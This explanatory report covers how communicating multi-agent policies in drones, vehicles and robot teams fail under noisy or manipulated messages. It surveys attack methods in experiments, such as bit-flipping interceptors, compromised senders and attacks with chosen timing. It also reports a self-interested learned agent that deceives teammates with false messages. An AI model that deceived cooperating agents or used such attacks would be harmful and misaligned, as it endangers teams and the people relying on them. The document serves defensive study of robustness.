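# Safety of agents that act on each other's messages when those messages are noisy or manipulated

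## What is a communication-based policy, and how can its messages be corrupted?

A communication-based policy is a rule that chooses an agent's action based on its own observations and messages from other agents. An agent is anything that senses, decides and acts, such as a drone, a car or a program built on a language model. Engineers may write the rule by hand, or a computer may learn it. These policies exist because several agents together usually know more than any one of them, but an agent that relies on messages can act on false ones.

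*Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment* (Fan, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tests how much messages help a simulated team of five drones acting as radio relays over a square 100 metres on a side. The drones had to keep as many as possible of ten moving points on the ground within range of at least one drone. Each drone sensed only what was near it, and exchanged messages only with drones to which it had a good enough radio link. The team covered 76% of the points on average with messages and 65% without them. Messages helped partly by reducing duplicated work, because a drone that hears from its neighbours can leave a patch of ground to them. With messages, 12% of the covered points had more than one drone in range, compared with 19% without. When every drone could reach every other, the team covered 78% of the points, one percentage point less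 than a team whose drones could see everything.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. N agents act in a world whose full state none of them sees. At each time step, agent i receives an observation oᵢ and takes an action aᵢ. The agents' combined actions produce a reward r, a number that the team shares, and move the world to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and those actions. The aim is to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … on average, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

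Because the agents see different parts of the world, they hold different beliefs about its state, and *When to Communicate* (2026) locates the value of communication in exactly that difference: each agent can settle some of what the others are unsure of. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, divide an agent's behaviour into two rules. A communication policy turns what agent j has observed into a message m(j→i) for agent i. An acting policy π then chooses what agent i does:

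aᵢ = πᵢ(τᵢ, the messages m(j→i) from every other agent j)

Here τᵢ is the agent's own history of observations and actions. If every agent can message every other agent, the acting policy receives N−1 messages at every step.

Reinforcement learning finds such policies by trial and error. A program acts, receives rewards, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. The policy is usually a neural network, and training usually happens in a simulator.

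In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, nine agents search a flat map for food of their own colour while avoiding poison, each using six short-range sensors. An agent that comes across another's food sends that agent eight numbers: its own coordinates and its six sensor readings of the distance to the food. Each agent keeps the latest message from each of the other eight, so its acting policy uses 64 numbers from messages and 93 of its own. The agents cannot get in each other's way, so they affect each other only through messages, which makes the effect of a false message easy to see.

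Agents commonly share their observations directly, but Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, point out that limits on bandwidth, power and weight often rule this out, and that agents can learn a more compact code instead. The drones of Fan and colleagues use such a code, each sending its neighbours a list of 64 numbers whose meaning no engineer chose. Other systems use ordinary language, as in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where every agent receives every message before it acts. The choice of format matters for safety because it affects how well a receiver can check a message. A receiver can compare a reported position with a map or with a car's plausible speed, but a learned vector is much harder to check because it has meaning only for the networks that trained together.

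*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) justifies listening to messages with the inequality H(o | o⁻) ≥ H(o | o⁻, m⁻), where o is an agent's next observation, o⁻ is its previous observation, m⁻ is the previous message, and H is the uncertainty that remains about o given the terms after the bar. In other words, an extra message never increases uncertainty on average. This is correct, but it assumes that the receiver knows how messages relate to the world. If somebody changes the messages after training, the receiver still interprets them as it learned to, and it can easily end up worse informed than if it had received no message.

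### How a message goes wrong

A benign message is sent in good faith, arrives as sent, and is accurate within normal sensor error. A noisy message has been changed, lost or delayed by accident. A manipulated message has been deliberately altered or invented to change what the receiver does (attack papers call the receiver the victim). "Corrupted" covers both noisy and manipulated messages.

Many messages are corrupted by accident in transit. Interference can change part of a signal or drown it out. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) represents loss by multiplying each message by 1 if its link works and by 0 if it does not. A lost message then looks like a row of zeros, which a carelessly designed system could confuse with a real report of zero. Delay is harder to notice. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Charalambous,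 Pappas and colleagues, 2025) lists outdated information among the ordinary conditions under which agents must decide. The resulting errors can be large. If a car travels at 30 metres a second, a report of its position that is half a second old is off by 15 metres.

A faulty sensor produces a different kind of noisy message, one that arrives exactly as the sender sent it but contains wrong information.

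Deliberate corruption can happen in the same two places. An attacker between sender and receiver can alter a message in transit. Sun and colleagues note that this is hard to trace because the sender still behaves normally. An attacker can also take over a legitimate team member, which still has valid credentials, and change its messages before it sends them.

A legitimate sender with aims of its own can corrupt messages without any intruder. Sun and colleagues cite work by Blumenkamp and colleagues in which self-interested agents communicated in ways that hurt the others' performance in a cooperative game. In Sun and colleagues' second simulation, ten distributors tell each other what customers have ordered. A distributor that misreported demand could leave a rival with the wrong stock.

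False information can also spread beyond the robots that received the original message. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that in a fleet, one robot's output becomes another robot's input. An uncompromised robot that has accepted a false report may repeat it to others.

### What encryption and signatures can establish

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message. A digital signature is a piece of data that the sender computes from the message and a secret key, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. According to *Digital Signatures*, an overview from the US standards agency NIST, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. It does not show that the content is true. The table shows what follows for each way a message can go wrong.

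| What goes wrong | What checking the signature achieves |
|---|---|
| Interference changes the message | The check fails, so a changed message becomes a missing one |
| The message never arrives | Nothing |
| The message arrives late, or someone replays an old one | Nothing, unless the sender also signed the time |
| Someone alters the message in transit | The check fails |
| An outsider poses as a team member | The check fails, if the outsider has no member's key |
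| The sender's sensor is faulty | The false message passes |
| An attacker controls the sender | The false message passes |
| The sender has its own reasons to mislead | The false message passes |

The identity check is worth a good deal even so. Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, study robot swarms in which a trusted authority gives every robot an identity before deployment and every robot signs what it sends. An attacker then cannot invent extra robots to outnumber the honest ones. But an attacker who obtains a robot's secret key can send misleading messages under that robot's name, and Wardega and colleagues simply count every such robot as hostile. ("Byzantine" is the standard word in computer science for a component that may behave in any way whatever, lying included.)

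Vehicle engineers reached the same view. In *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Pre-standardization study on Misbehaviour Detection; Release 2* (2020), the European telecommunications standards body ETSI warned that certificate-based security cannot prevent attacks on the meaning of the data, so connected vehicles need a way to detect misbehaving senders. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2023) defines a "misbehaving entity" as a station that sends false or misleading messages using valid certificates, and expressly includes both faulty stations and attackers. Including both is sensible for the receiver, because a false report of an obstacle can make a car brake whether it came from a broken sensor or an attacker.

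An authority can withdraw its trust from a bad sender, but this takes time. At the time of the 2020 study, European policy required the authority only to refuse the station new certificates and wait for the old ones to expire, and a station could hold up to three months' supply. Reporting is also slow. Under the 2023 specification, a vehicle sends its report when it has a connection and does not wait for a verdict. The receiver therefore has to decide alone what to do about a message when it arrives.

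### What attackers can change, and what they know

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. Two experiments with different threat models can produce very different results for the same policy, so researchers need to state their assumptions exactly.

One common assumption is that the attacker can change every message, but only slightly. Another is that the attacker can make arbitrary changes to a limited number, C, of the N−1 messages reaching a receiver at one step. For example, a receiver might head for the average of eight reported positions, each between −1 and 1. Shifting all eight by at most 0.05 moves the average by at most 0.05. Changing a single report from −1 to 1 moves the average by 0.25, and changing three reports can move it by 0.75.

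Sun and colleagues argue for allowing arbitrary changes to messages because many realistic attacks are numerically large even when they look innocuous, such as swapping one word in a sentence. Arbitrary changes also fit a compromised sender, who has no need to stay close to the truth. Small changes fit an attacker who fears detection, but that model also assumes the attacker has access to every channel. Standen and colleagues combine the two models by capping both the size of each change and the number of messages changed. They also assume that the attacker wants to strike at as few time steps as possible.

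Sun and colleagues further assume that C is less than (N−1)/2, so corrupted messages are always a minority of those an agent receives. In a team of nine, each agent receives eight messages and C can be at most 3. In a team of four, C can be at most 1, and in a team of three it must be 0, so the assumption allows no corrupted messages in very small teams. The receiver does not know which messages are corrupted, and different ones may be corrupted at the next step. Sun and colleagues propose a defence that uses small subsets of the messages and relies on this minority condition.

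Sun and colleagues defend the condition by saying that each channel takes effort to attack and that hardware failures usually affect only a few channels. Both points are reasonable for independent failures but much weaker for a shared fault, where a single cause corrupts many messages at once, such as interference on a radio band that the whole team uses. They also say that accidental corruption is no worse than an attack, but this is true only if the accident corrupts no more than C messages. Poor links also lower the limit, because a drone that hears from two neighbours cannot receive even one bad report if good reports are to outnumber bad ones. And where agents pass messages on in several rounds before they act, as the drones of Fan and colleagues can, one bad message in the first round may distort many of the messages in the last.

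Threat models also differ in which agents the attacker reaches. Standen and colleagues distinguish attacks on the messages one agent receives from attacks on broadcasts, which reach the whole team. They also distinguish altering existing messages from injecting new ones. An experiment on a single receiver concentrates all the harm on one agent, so its result does not estimate how the whole team would fare.

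Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the receiver's policy, and a black-box attacker does not. An attack is adaptive if it chooses its messages to do the most harm to the particular policy it faces. Sending random numbers is not adaptive, though it can still do harm. Standen and colleagues assume full knowledge because they want to study the worst case. Wardega and colleagues go further and let the hostile robots coordinate with each other and move freely. Few real attackers will have all of these advantages, but a defence that works against the strongest attacker within a threat model also works against the weaker ones.

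Designers train most of the policies under attack in a simulator where every message is benign, often with help that will be absent in deployment. For example, the drones of Fan and colleagues learn alongside a second network that sees the entire map. The designers then freeze the policy and deploy it with only local observations and messages as input. Most methods need messages in use as well as in training, according to *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so an operator who suspects the messages cannot just switch them off and expect the policy to keep working. Because these policies receive no false messages in training, they have no opportunity to learn to discount them before deployment.

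## How do noise and manipulated messages lead a well-trained agent into unsafe actions?

A well-trained agent acts on false messages because acting on messages was right in training. Suppose a car estimates its distance to an obstacle from its own sensor, whose error has a standard deviation of 10 metres, and from a message whose error has a standard deviation of 2 metres. If the errors are independent and average zero, the most accurate weighted average gives the message a weight of 10²/(10² + 2²), or 0.96. This cuts the typical error from 10 metres to just under 2. But with this weight, a message that is wrong by 100 metres moves the estimate by 96 metres.

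Training pushes a neural network in the same direction, even though the network does not compute this formula, because training strengthens the influence of inputs that help to earn reward. If one training message in twenty had been wrong by 100 metres, too high or too low at random, the best fixed weight would have been about 0.17. A more flexible rule would discount only the messages that clash badly with the car's own sensor, but a network can learn such a rule only if its training includes messages that should be discounted.

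In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, Koirala and Campbell (2026) trained simulated robots to cross a shared space by imitating an expert controller that could see every robot. Each robot sensed only its nearest neighbour and exchanged learned messages with the rest. With four robots, the collision rate was 3% with messages and 69% without them. A simpler policy that imitated the expert and never used messages had a collision rate of 38%. This suggests that a policy designed to use messages can do worse without them than a policy that never had them. The evidence is thin, because Koirala and Campbell do not say whether they retrained the policy for the 69% result or just cut off its messages, and because with eight robots the two policies without messages had similar collision rates, 47% and 52%.

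Such heavy reliance is not always necessary. Standen and colleagues compared agents that share everything they observe with agents that choose from only four possible messages. In a simulated road network with four junctions, the four-message agents did slightly better without an attack (an average reward of −25.8 against −28.2). Under attack, their reward never fell below −32.8, while the reward of the agents that shared everything fell below −200. But in a navigation game, the small vocabulary reduced the reward from 1.56 to 0.68 even without an attack.

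### Reports that the receiver cannot check

A message is most useful when it describes something the receiver cannot see, but that is also when the receiver is least able to check it. *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (Seraj, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) studies teams in which some robots cannot sense their surroundings. In one task, scouts with short-range vision search a grid for prey, and a robot without sensors has to capture it. If a message sends that robot to the wrong square, the robot observes nothing on the way that would contradict the message.

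The HearSee task in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues, 2026) splits the information differently. One agent observes the target but does not know its own position, while its partner observes both agents' positions but not the target, so neither can check the other's report against its own observations.

These tasks are extreme cases because researchers designed them to make communication necessary. Most vehicles can see part of what others report to them, so they can check that part themselves. But the check may come too late. A robot that arrives at an empty square wastes a few moves, while a car that enters a blind junction on a false report of a clear road may not have room to stop.

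### Reliance on a few channels

Many learned policies also set how much each sender counts. In Koirala and Campbell's design, the receiver scores each sender and scales the scores into weights that add up to 1. The receiver can therefore shift its attention between senders but cannot ignore them all, even when every message is false. The scores also depend on the messages' content, so a false message can increase its own weight.

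Training can concentrate communication on a few channels. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined T2MAC, a policy in which agents learn whom to contact. They found that 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the traffic, so a busy channel carried, on average, more than five times as much as a quiet one. They attribute this to training settling into a pattern that works and not finding a better one. Their defence is to retrain the policy to spread its traffic, which a later section compares with other defences.

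Their more detailed figures suggest that traffic was less concentrated. In a nine-agent task from the combat game StarCraft II, the busiest channel had a frequency of 47.3 and the average channel 28.6, so the busiest 30% of channels could have carried at most about half the traffic. Still, the busiest channel was nearly six times as active as the quietest.

Agents that exchange many messages are not necessarily influenced much by them. Standen and colleagues tested influence more directly by comparing attacks on randomly chosen messages with attacks on the messages to which the receiver was most sensitive. In one predator–prey game, their most damaging attack cut the reward from 35.6 to 20.8 when it targeted random messages and to 17.1 when it targeted the sensitive ones. In the large road network, targeting the sensitive messages brought no consistent advantage. Some channels matter more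 than others, but in these experiments an attacker who reached a few arbitrary channels could do most of the damage possible by attacking the sensitive ones.

### Eight reports of one obstacle

A small example shows the difference between noise and manipulation. A car cannot see an obstacle ahead but receives eight reports of the distance to it: 40, 41, 39, 40, 42, 38, 40 and 40 metres. The car can combine the reports by taking their mean or their median, which for eight numbers is the average of the middle two when sorted.

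| What happens to the reports | Mean (m) | Median (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 |
| One 40 becomes 400 | 85 | 40 |
| Three 40s become 400 | 175 | 41.5 |
| All four 40s become 400 | 220 | 221 |
| All four 40s and the 42 become 400 | 265 | 400 |
| Every report rises by 20 | 60 | 60 |

If the car is supposed to brake for anything within 50 metres, it should already be braking. If it uses the mean, one false report can make it drive on. Distances cannot be negative, so one false report can lower this mean by at most 5.25 metres, but it can raise it by any amount. The median still works with three false reports, because the middle two values still come from honest reports, but it fails with four.

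Ordinary sensor noise tends to partly cancel in the mean, because some reports are too high and others too low. If the eight errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 2 metres, the error of the mean has a standard deviation of 2/√8, or about 0.7 metres. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by choosing errors that all push the mean in the same direction.

Both rules fail in the last row of the table, which shows a shared fault. The reports agree as closely as before, so comparing them does not reveal the fault. Partly shared errors also limit how much averaging helps. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the mean of n reports is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), where σ is the standard deviation of a single report. With σ at 2 metres and ρ at 0.5, eight reports give 1.5 metres, and even an unlimited number would give 1.4. An error in a map that every sender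 uses can cause a shared fault. The false collision alerts that airliners received near Washington in 2025 may also have come from a shared fault.

### Are accidents ever worse than attacks?

Sun and colleagues' claim that accidents are no worse than attacks depends on their limit on corrupted messages, because the worst attack within that limit is at least as bad as any accident within it. For the eight reports, the limit is three, and corrupting three cannot move the median outside the honest range of 38 to 42 metres. A fault that adds 20 metres to all eight reports exceeds the limit and moves the median to 60 metres.

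In experiments, even accidental errors within the limit can do more harm than an attack, because the attack researchers find may not be the worst one possible. Ma and colleagues replaced messages with random values from the valid range, and separately trained an attacker to do as much harm as it could. T2MAC's win rate in the StarCraft task fell from 81.2% to 32.1% with random messages and to 27.8% under the trained attack. In a traffic task it fell from 91.7% to 43.6% with random messages but only to 45.8% under the trained attack. The worst possible attack must do at least as much harm as random messages, so the trained attacker had evidently missed it. The harm measured under an attack is therefore only a minimum for the harm that is possible.

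Random messages do so much damage here because they entirely replace the sender's information with something equally plausible.

When changes are small, their timing can greatly affect how much harm they do. In Standen and colleagues' large road network, two attacks had the same limit on the size of each change and acted on about three quarters of the time steps. Both reversed the targeted car's choice between stopping and going almost every time. Under one attack, there were 0.17 collisions per episode on average, compared with 0.14 without an attack. The other targeted the moments when the choice mattered most, which noise would hit only by chance, and raised the average to 22.

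### How an error spreads and lasts

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) warns that coordination quickly breaks down as malicious messages propagate. For example, suppose the false report of 400 metres goes to eight cars, and each passes on the mean of the reports it receives. A ninth car then gets eight reports of about 85 metres. Because these reports agree, taking their median does not remove the error. One manipulated message has corrupted all eight reports in a single step, even though the cars that sent them were honest. If the eight cars had used the median, the error would not have reached the ninth car.

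Errors also spread through agents' actions. Koirala and Campbell made two of their four robots head straight for their goals and ignore the other robots. The collision rate rose from 3% to 19%, and even the expert that could see every robot went from no collisions to 5%. A robot that swerves or speeds up because of a false message would be just as hard for its neighbours to predict, though nobody had misled the two robots in this experiment.

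An error can outlast the message that caused it. When communication drops out, Kafadar and colleagues' agents predict forward from the last information they had, so if the last message before the gap was false, the predictions start from a false position. Koirala and Campbell's robots begin each new plan from the previous one, which helps them when messages stop arriving but can carry part of a bad plan into later steps.

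### What training for bad links achieves

Designers can prepare a policy for unreliable links, often with good results. The simplest method is to delete messages during training. *Message-Dropout* (Kim, Cho and Sung, 2019) deleted each sender's messages at random, so a receiver with eight senders could meet any of 256 combinations of present and missing messages. This helped when half the links later failed, but when all of them failed, agents that had never used messages did better.

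Kafadar and colleagues instead train a second network to predict what a missing message would have contained. In the HearSee task, the average return was about −24 when every message arrived. When none arrived, it was −102.6 with a standard predictor and −37.5 with a predictor trained to focus on situations that led to high reward. The latter predictor also helped in two of the other four tasks. In the remaining two, losing every message made little difference with either predictor.

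Koirala and Campbell got a similar benefit without such training. Their robots still reached their goals when messages were missing for 75% of an episode, because they could continue with their earlier plans. When messages were missing for 95% of an episode, only one robot succeeded.

Seraj and colleagues simulated noise by randomly flipping bits in 16-bit messages during training. At a signal-to-noise ratio they call poor, the team of robots performed 4.57% worse than with a perfect channel. By their formula, about 2% of bits flip at that ratio, so roughly 28% of messages contain an error. When noise overwhelmed the signal, performance fell to about the level of a team without communication, as it should when messages carry no information. Noise that changed with the distance between robots reduced performance considerably more, even when the signal was strong.

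Delay is harder to train for, because an old message may still be useful. In *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) score each possible exchange by estimating the benefit of having the delayed message instead of none, then subtracting a penalty for how far the delay changes the receiver's choice of action. An agent requests a message only if it predicts a positive score. On one StarCraft map, with delays of one to five time steps, the win rate fell from 87.5% under the mildest delays to 63.3% under the worst, which was still the best of eight methods. In a navigation task, a policy trained only on mild delays scored −1.93 under the worst delays, almost the same as the −1.89 of a policy trained on the worst delays.

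None of this gives much reason to expect protection against an adaptive attack. Training for noise maximises average reward over random errors, while an attacker looks for the error that gives the lowest reward. A policy with a high average reward can still do very badly on that error. In Seraj and colleagues' setting, suppose an attacker flips eight of a message's 16 bits. At a 2% error rate, noise would make that exact change about twice in every hundred trillion messages, so it would almost certainly never occur in training.

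Methods that prepare agents for lost messages have a different weakness, which is that they do not detect false ones. Kafadar and colleagues' predictor takes over when an agent detects that a message is missing, so a plausible false message does not trigger it. Random deletion might help a little by making the receiver less dependent on any one sender, but it does not teach the receiver to recognise a false message. Gao and colleagues' score cannot reflect whether a message is true, because the receiver computes it before the message arrives.

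Some training for unreliable communication could make manipulation more effective. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* describes a method that labels each link as good or lossy, then adds reward when an agent's actions depend on messages from good links and subtracts it when they depend on messages from lossy ones. This is reasonable if lossy links are the only danger, but a compromised sender can have a good link, and the method would then train the receiver to rely on that sender more.

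## How much harm have manipulated messages done in experiments with learned policies?

An agent can learn to mislead its team without anyone designing an attack. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained simulated agents to cooperate on a grid, then replaced one with an agent trained to maximize only its own reward, which did not favour deception or harm to the others. They froze the other agents' policies while the new agent learned how to move and what messages to send.

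The experiments used three tasks. In the coverage task, six agents try to visit every free cell, and an agent earns a reward only for entering a cell that no agent has visited before. A split version of this task rewards only the cells on the right-hand side of the map. In path planning, 16 agents earn a reward for each step they spend at their own goals, and no two can occupy the same cell. Agents see only what is near them and exchange learned messages with others in range. The table gives the average reward of a cooperative agent.

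| Team | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative, with messages | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| All cooperative, without messages | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
| One self-interested agent, which stays silent | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| One self-interested agent, which sends messages | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| The same, after the cooperative agents train again | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |

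A self-interested agent that sent messages reduced the cooperative agents' reward by 22% in coverage, 27% in split coverage and 68% in path planning, compared with one that stayed silent. Its own reward rose by 128%, 229% and 112% in the same tasks. The cooperative agents also did worse in all three tasks than a team that never communicated, though only slightly in split coverage. This last comparison is less exact because the team without messages had no self-interested agent competing with it.

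To check whether the messages were false, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct a sender's observations from its message. The reconstructions matched what the cooperative agents had seen but not what the self-interested agent had seen. The other agents ended up with false information about which cells the team had already covered.

Competition made lying worthwhile. When the self-interested agent did not share its area with the others, its messages made no difference to anyone's performance.

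The team recovered most of its losses once the cooperative agents resumed training alongside the self-interested one. In the coverage task, the self-interested agent then earned 32.9, less than the 45.5 it had earned by staying silent. But only the cooperative agents trained in this phase, and Blumenkamp and Prorok left for future work the case where both sides keep learning. Recovery also required further training with rewards, which may not be possible for robots already in use.

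### Attackers trained to lower the team's reward

The attacker in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* takes over one randomly chosen agent and learns to lower the team's reward by changing that agent's messages, with a penalty for straying far from the originals. The agent otherwise behaves as before, so its actions do not reveal the attack. The attacker has no access to the other agents' networks, but it can train against the team and observe the reward.

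In one task, three predators hunted six prey on a small grid, and each catch needed two predators acting at once. The attack cut the team's return by 40%, and by 33% in a version that penalised failed catches. The attacker might have done more harm, because its training stopped when the return reached a preset threshold. However, each predator hears from only two others, so one compromised sender controls half of its incoming messages, more than Sun and colleagues assume.

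The attack did less harm in a traffic game where cars choose between accelerating and braking. With one junction and at most five cars, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2%. With four junctions and up to 20 cars, it fell from 94.9% to 88.75%, but the 88.75% figure has a margin of error of 7.29 points, so the attack may have had no effect in that setting. The attack also sharply reduced the win rate of three-agent teams in two StarCraft II scenarios. In one scenario, only a scout knows where the enemy is, so its teammates have to rely on its messages.

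Before training, the attacker in effect added random noise to the messages. This noise did little harm in the predator task, unlike the random messages in Ma and colleagues' tests, which replaced the originals entirely.

Newer policies do not look clearly harder to mislead. T2MAC also lost heavily in Ma and colleagues' 2025 tests, although the attacks and tasks differ too much to compare the results directly with the 2021 figures.

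### An attack learned from recordings

*Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presents an attacker that learns from recordings of what the robots observed, sent and did, without practising against the team or seeing its rewards. It assumes that the robots' usual actions are good for them, and learns to alter messages so that they act differently. The attacker intercepts the robots' 16-bit messages and flips some of the bits, a change that a digital signature would expose.

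Wu and colleagues tested this in simulation and then on small wheeled robots in a remotely operated laboratory. In the first of three tasks, robots that cannot see the prey must chase it using messages from robots that can. In the second, robots with short-range vision tell each other where the prey is. In the third, a speaker tells a listener which of three coloured goals to go to. The table compares the effect of the attack on the real robots with the effect of flipping the same number of bits at random.

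| Task | Reward, random flips | Reward, trained attack | Contacts with target, random flips | Contacts with target, trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing unseen prey | −0.18 | −0.71 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Sharing the prey's location | −0.02 | −0.78 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Speaker and listener | −0.21 | −0.43 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

The second row averages Wu and colleagues' results for individual robots, because their summary table repeats the first task's attack results where this average should be.

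The paper's headline figure is that the attack reduced the real robots' reward by 201% on average. That reduction is relative to random flipping rather than normal operation, and the averages come from only three episodes. The 465% reduction reported in simulation is also relative to a baseline attack. Reductions above 100% are possible because rewards can be negative, and percentages become almost meaningless when the baseline is near zero. In the second task, the fall from −0.02 to −0.78 is 3,800%. The falls in the other two tasks are 294% and 105%, which average about 200%, so the published figure may leave the second task out.

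Compared with no attack, each bit that the trained attacker flipped reduced the robots' reward by 0.11, 0.04 and 0.13 in the three simulated tasks, while each random flip reduced it by 0.01, 0.00 and 0.04. In the second task, random flipping had almost no effect however many bits it changed, because the robots could also use their own observations. The trained attack still worked there, and the simulated predators ignored prey they could see.

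### Worse off than without messages

Sun and colleagues attacked the messages sent to a single agent. Their food-gathering task had nine agents and their stock-management task had ten. At each step, an attacker replaced one, two or three of the messages that agent received. They trained the attacker to minimise that agent's reward, and also tried simpler attacks. In the food task, a simple attacker sent random extreme values. In the stock task, it misreported demand, for example by presenting the most popular product as the least popular.

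The reward of undefended agents dropped sharply in both tasks. Under the strongest trained attacks it sometimes fell below the non-communicating baseline, the average reward of an agent trained to act on its own observations alone. Sun and colleagues give these rewards only as charts, averaged over five training runs, so the size of the drop is hard to state exactly. (A later section explains the defence they propose.)

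How an attacked agent compares with one that receives no messages matters more than how far its performance drops. An agent that loses half of what it gained from messages is still better off with them, but one that falls below the no-message baseline would have done better without them. In the food task, true messages improve performance a lot, but the attack changed at most three of eight messages and pushed performance below that baseline.

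Their third experiment used learned messages. Nine agents each saw a five-by-five-pixel patch of a handwritten digit and moved around the image while exchanging messages before naming the digit. A trained attack made their answers much less accurate. Random false messages did only moderate harm when there were a few, but a lot of harm when there were six. Each agent averaged its incoming messages, which dilutes a few random errors.

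### When a changed action does no harm

Earlier attackers mostly picked their targets arbitrarily. In May 2026, Standen and colleagues studied how to choose which messages to change, which agent should receive them, and when. They tested thirty scenarios, combining five games, two ways of communicating and three attack frequencies. The teams had three agents in the navigation and predator–prey games, up to five in the small traffic game and up to 20 in the large one. Choosing the message, recipient and timing carefully, and aiming for more harmful actions, improved on existing attacks in half of the scenarios.

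In the small traffic game, as in the large one, changing the receiver's action did not necessarily hurt the team. One attack, made on about three quarters of the time steps, changed the car's action every time, yet the team still averaged 0.01 collisions per episode, the same as without an attack. Another attack changed the action only 54% of the time but raised the average to 1.48.

The agents in these experiments estimate a value Q(a) for each action a, which is the total future reward they expect after taking it. If the estimates are accurate, taking action a instead of the best action lowers that reward by about max Q − Q(a). This difference is often tiny. The game deducts 10 points for a collision and 0.01 for each time step a car spends on the road, so one collision loses as much reward as about a thousand extra steps. A car that stops for no reason therefore loses very little compared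 with one that drives into an occupied junction.

An attacker that looks for moments when the receiver is easy to sway may therefore mostly find moments when the choice does not matter. The results for the large traffic game support this. Attacks that only tried to change the action lowered the reward from −28.2 to about −31, while attacks that also considered how much the new action would lower the reward brought it down to between −150 and −230. The cars have only two actions, stop and go, so both kinds of attack push a car towards the same alternative. Most of the difference must come from which car they attacked and when.

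A bad action also does not always worsen a team's results. When agents could choose from only four messages, no attack significantly reduced the number of prey they caught or increased collisions in the small traffic game. When attacks had any effect in these games, they mainly delayed the team.

In the navigation game, attacks on about a quarter of the time steps raised the reward from 1.56 to as much as 2.04, and more agents reached the goal. Attacks on three quarters of the steps lowered it to as little as 0.48. Standen and colleagues attribute the improvement to policies that had settled on a mediocre way of doing the task, which an occasional forced change improved. This weakens their assumption that the agents were well trained. It also means a small effect on reward can hide a real loss of control over the agent.

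### From lost reward to physical harm

Most of these experiments report lost reward, which combines serious and minor outcomes. In Sun and colleagues' food task, an agent loses 0.5 for every step until it has eaten all its food, and 1 for touching poison. Touching poison lowers the reward as much as two more steps of searching, so a fall in average reward could mean that false messages led the agent into poison or only slowed it down. In the stock task, the penalty is the gap between stock and demand, and a distributor can correct a bad order at the next step.

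Rare accidents are especially hard to detect from averages. Under the traffic game's formula, an attack that caused one extra collision in a thousand episodes would lower the average reward by 0.01, as much as a single car spending one more step on the road. A test of 100 episodes, the number Blumenkamp and Prorok used, would have about a 10% chance of including such a collision.

Collision counts are a better measure, but "collision" has different meanings in these experiments. In Standen and colleagues' traffic games, two cars collide when they occupy the same tile. This resembles an accident, although the game doesn't model braking distances or degrees of damage. In Wu and colleagues' work, a collision is contact with the target, which is the robots' goal, so the attack did harm by reducing collisions. Their laboratory forbids real crashes, so they worked out contacts afterwards from the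 robots' recorded paths. The experiment shows that false messages can send physical robots to the wrong place, but it did not test whether such messages can make robots crash.

The attackers also had advantages that would be hard to get outside a laboratory. Standen and colleagues' attacker knew the whole policy. The attackers in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* and in Sun and colleagues' experiments could practise against their targets. Wu and colleagues' attacker needed less, but it still had access to what every robot observed and sent, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting enough recordings might alert the target. Most of the policies under attack had no defence. Real vehicles may also have separate safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, that could stop some bad decisions from causing a crash.

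In two independent studies with different tasks and kinds of attacker, a few false messages left an undefended agent worse off than if it had never used messages. This is good evidence that such harm can occur, but weak evidence about the size of the danger in any particular system. The drops in reward depend heavily on the task, the size of the team and the value the designers assigned to each outcome, and none of the experiments estimates how often someone would attempt such an attack or how often it would injure anyone.

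## Has this happened in systems already in use?

Conflicting instructions have led an airliner into a fatal collision. False messages have made other airliners dodge an aircraft that did not exist, and have stopped high-speed trains. In 2026, a researcher found that software built for AI agents at several organisations would carry out requests it should have refused.

People operated the aircraft and trains under written rules and procedures, not learned policies, so the incidents give no direct evidence about how a neural network reacts to a false message. But much like a learned policy, the pilots and drivers had seconds to act on a report they could not fully check, under a rule written in the expectation that such reports would be true. A written rule is also easier to exploit in one respect, because the manual states how people will respond to an alert.

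Incidents show that harm can occur without the advantages that attackers have in the laboratory. They are poor evidence of how often harm occurs, because a false message that everyone ignored seldom leaves a public record. Their causes are also harder to establish than in an experiment, because nobody can repeat the events without the message.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

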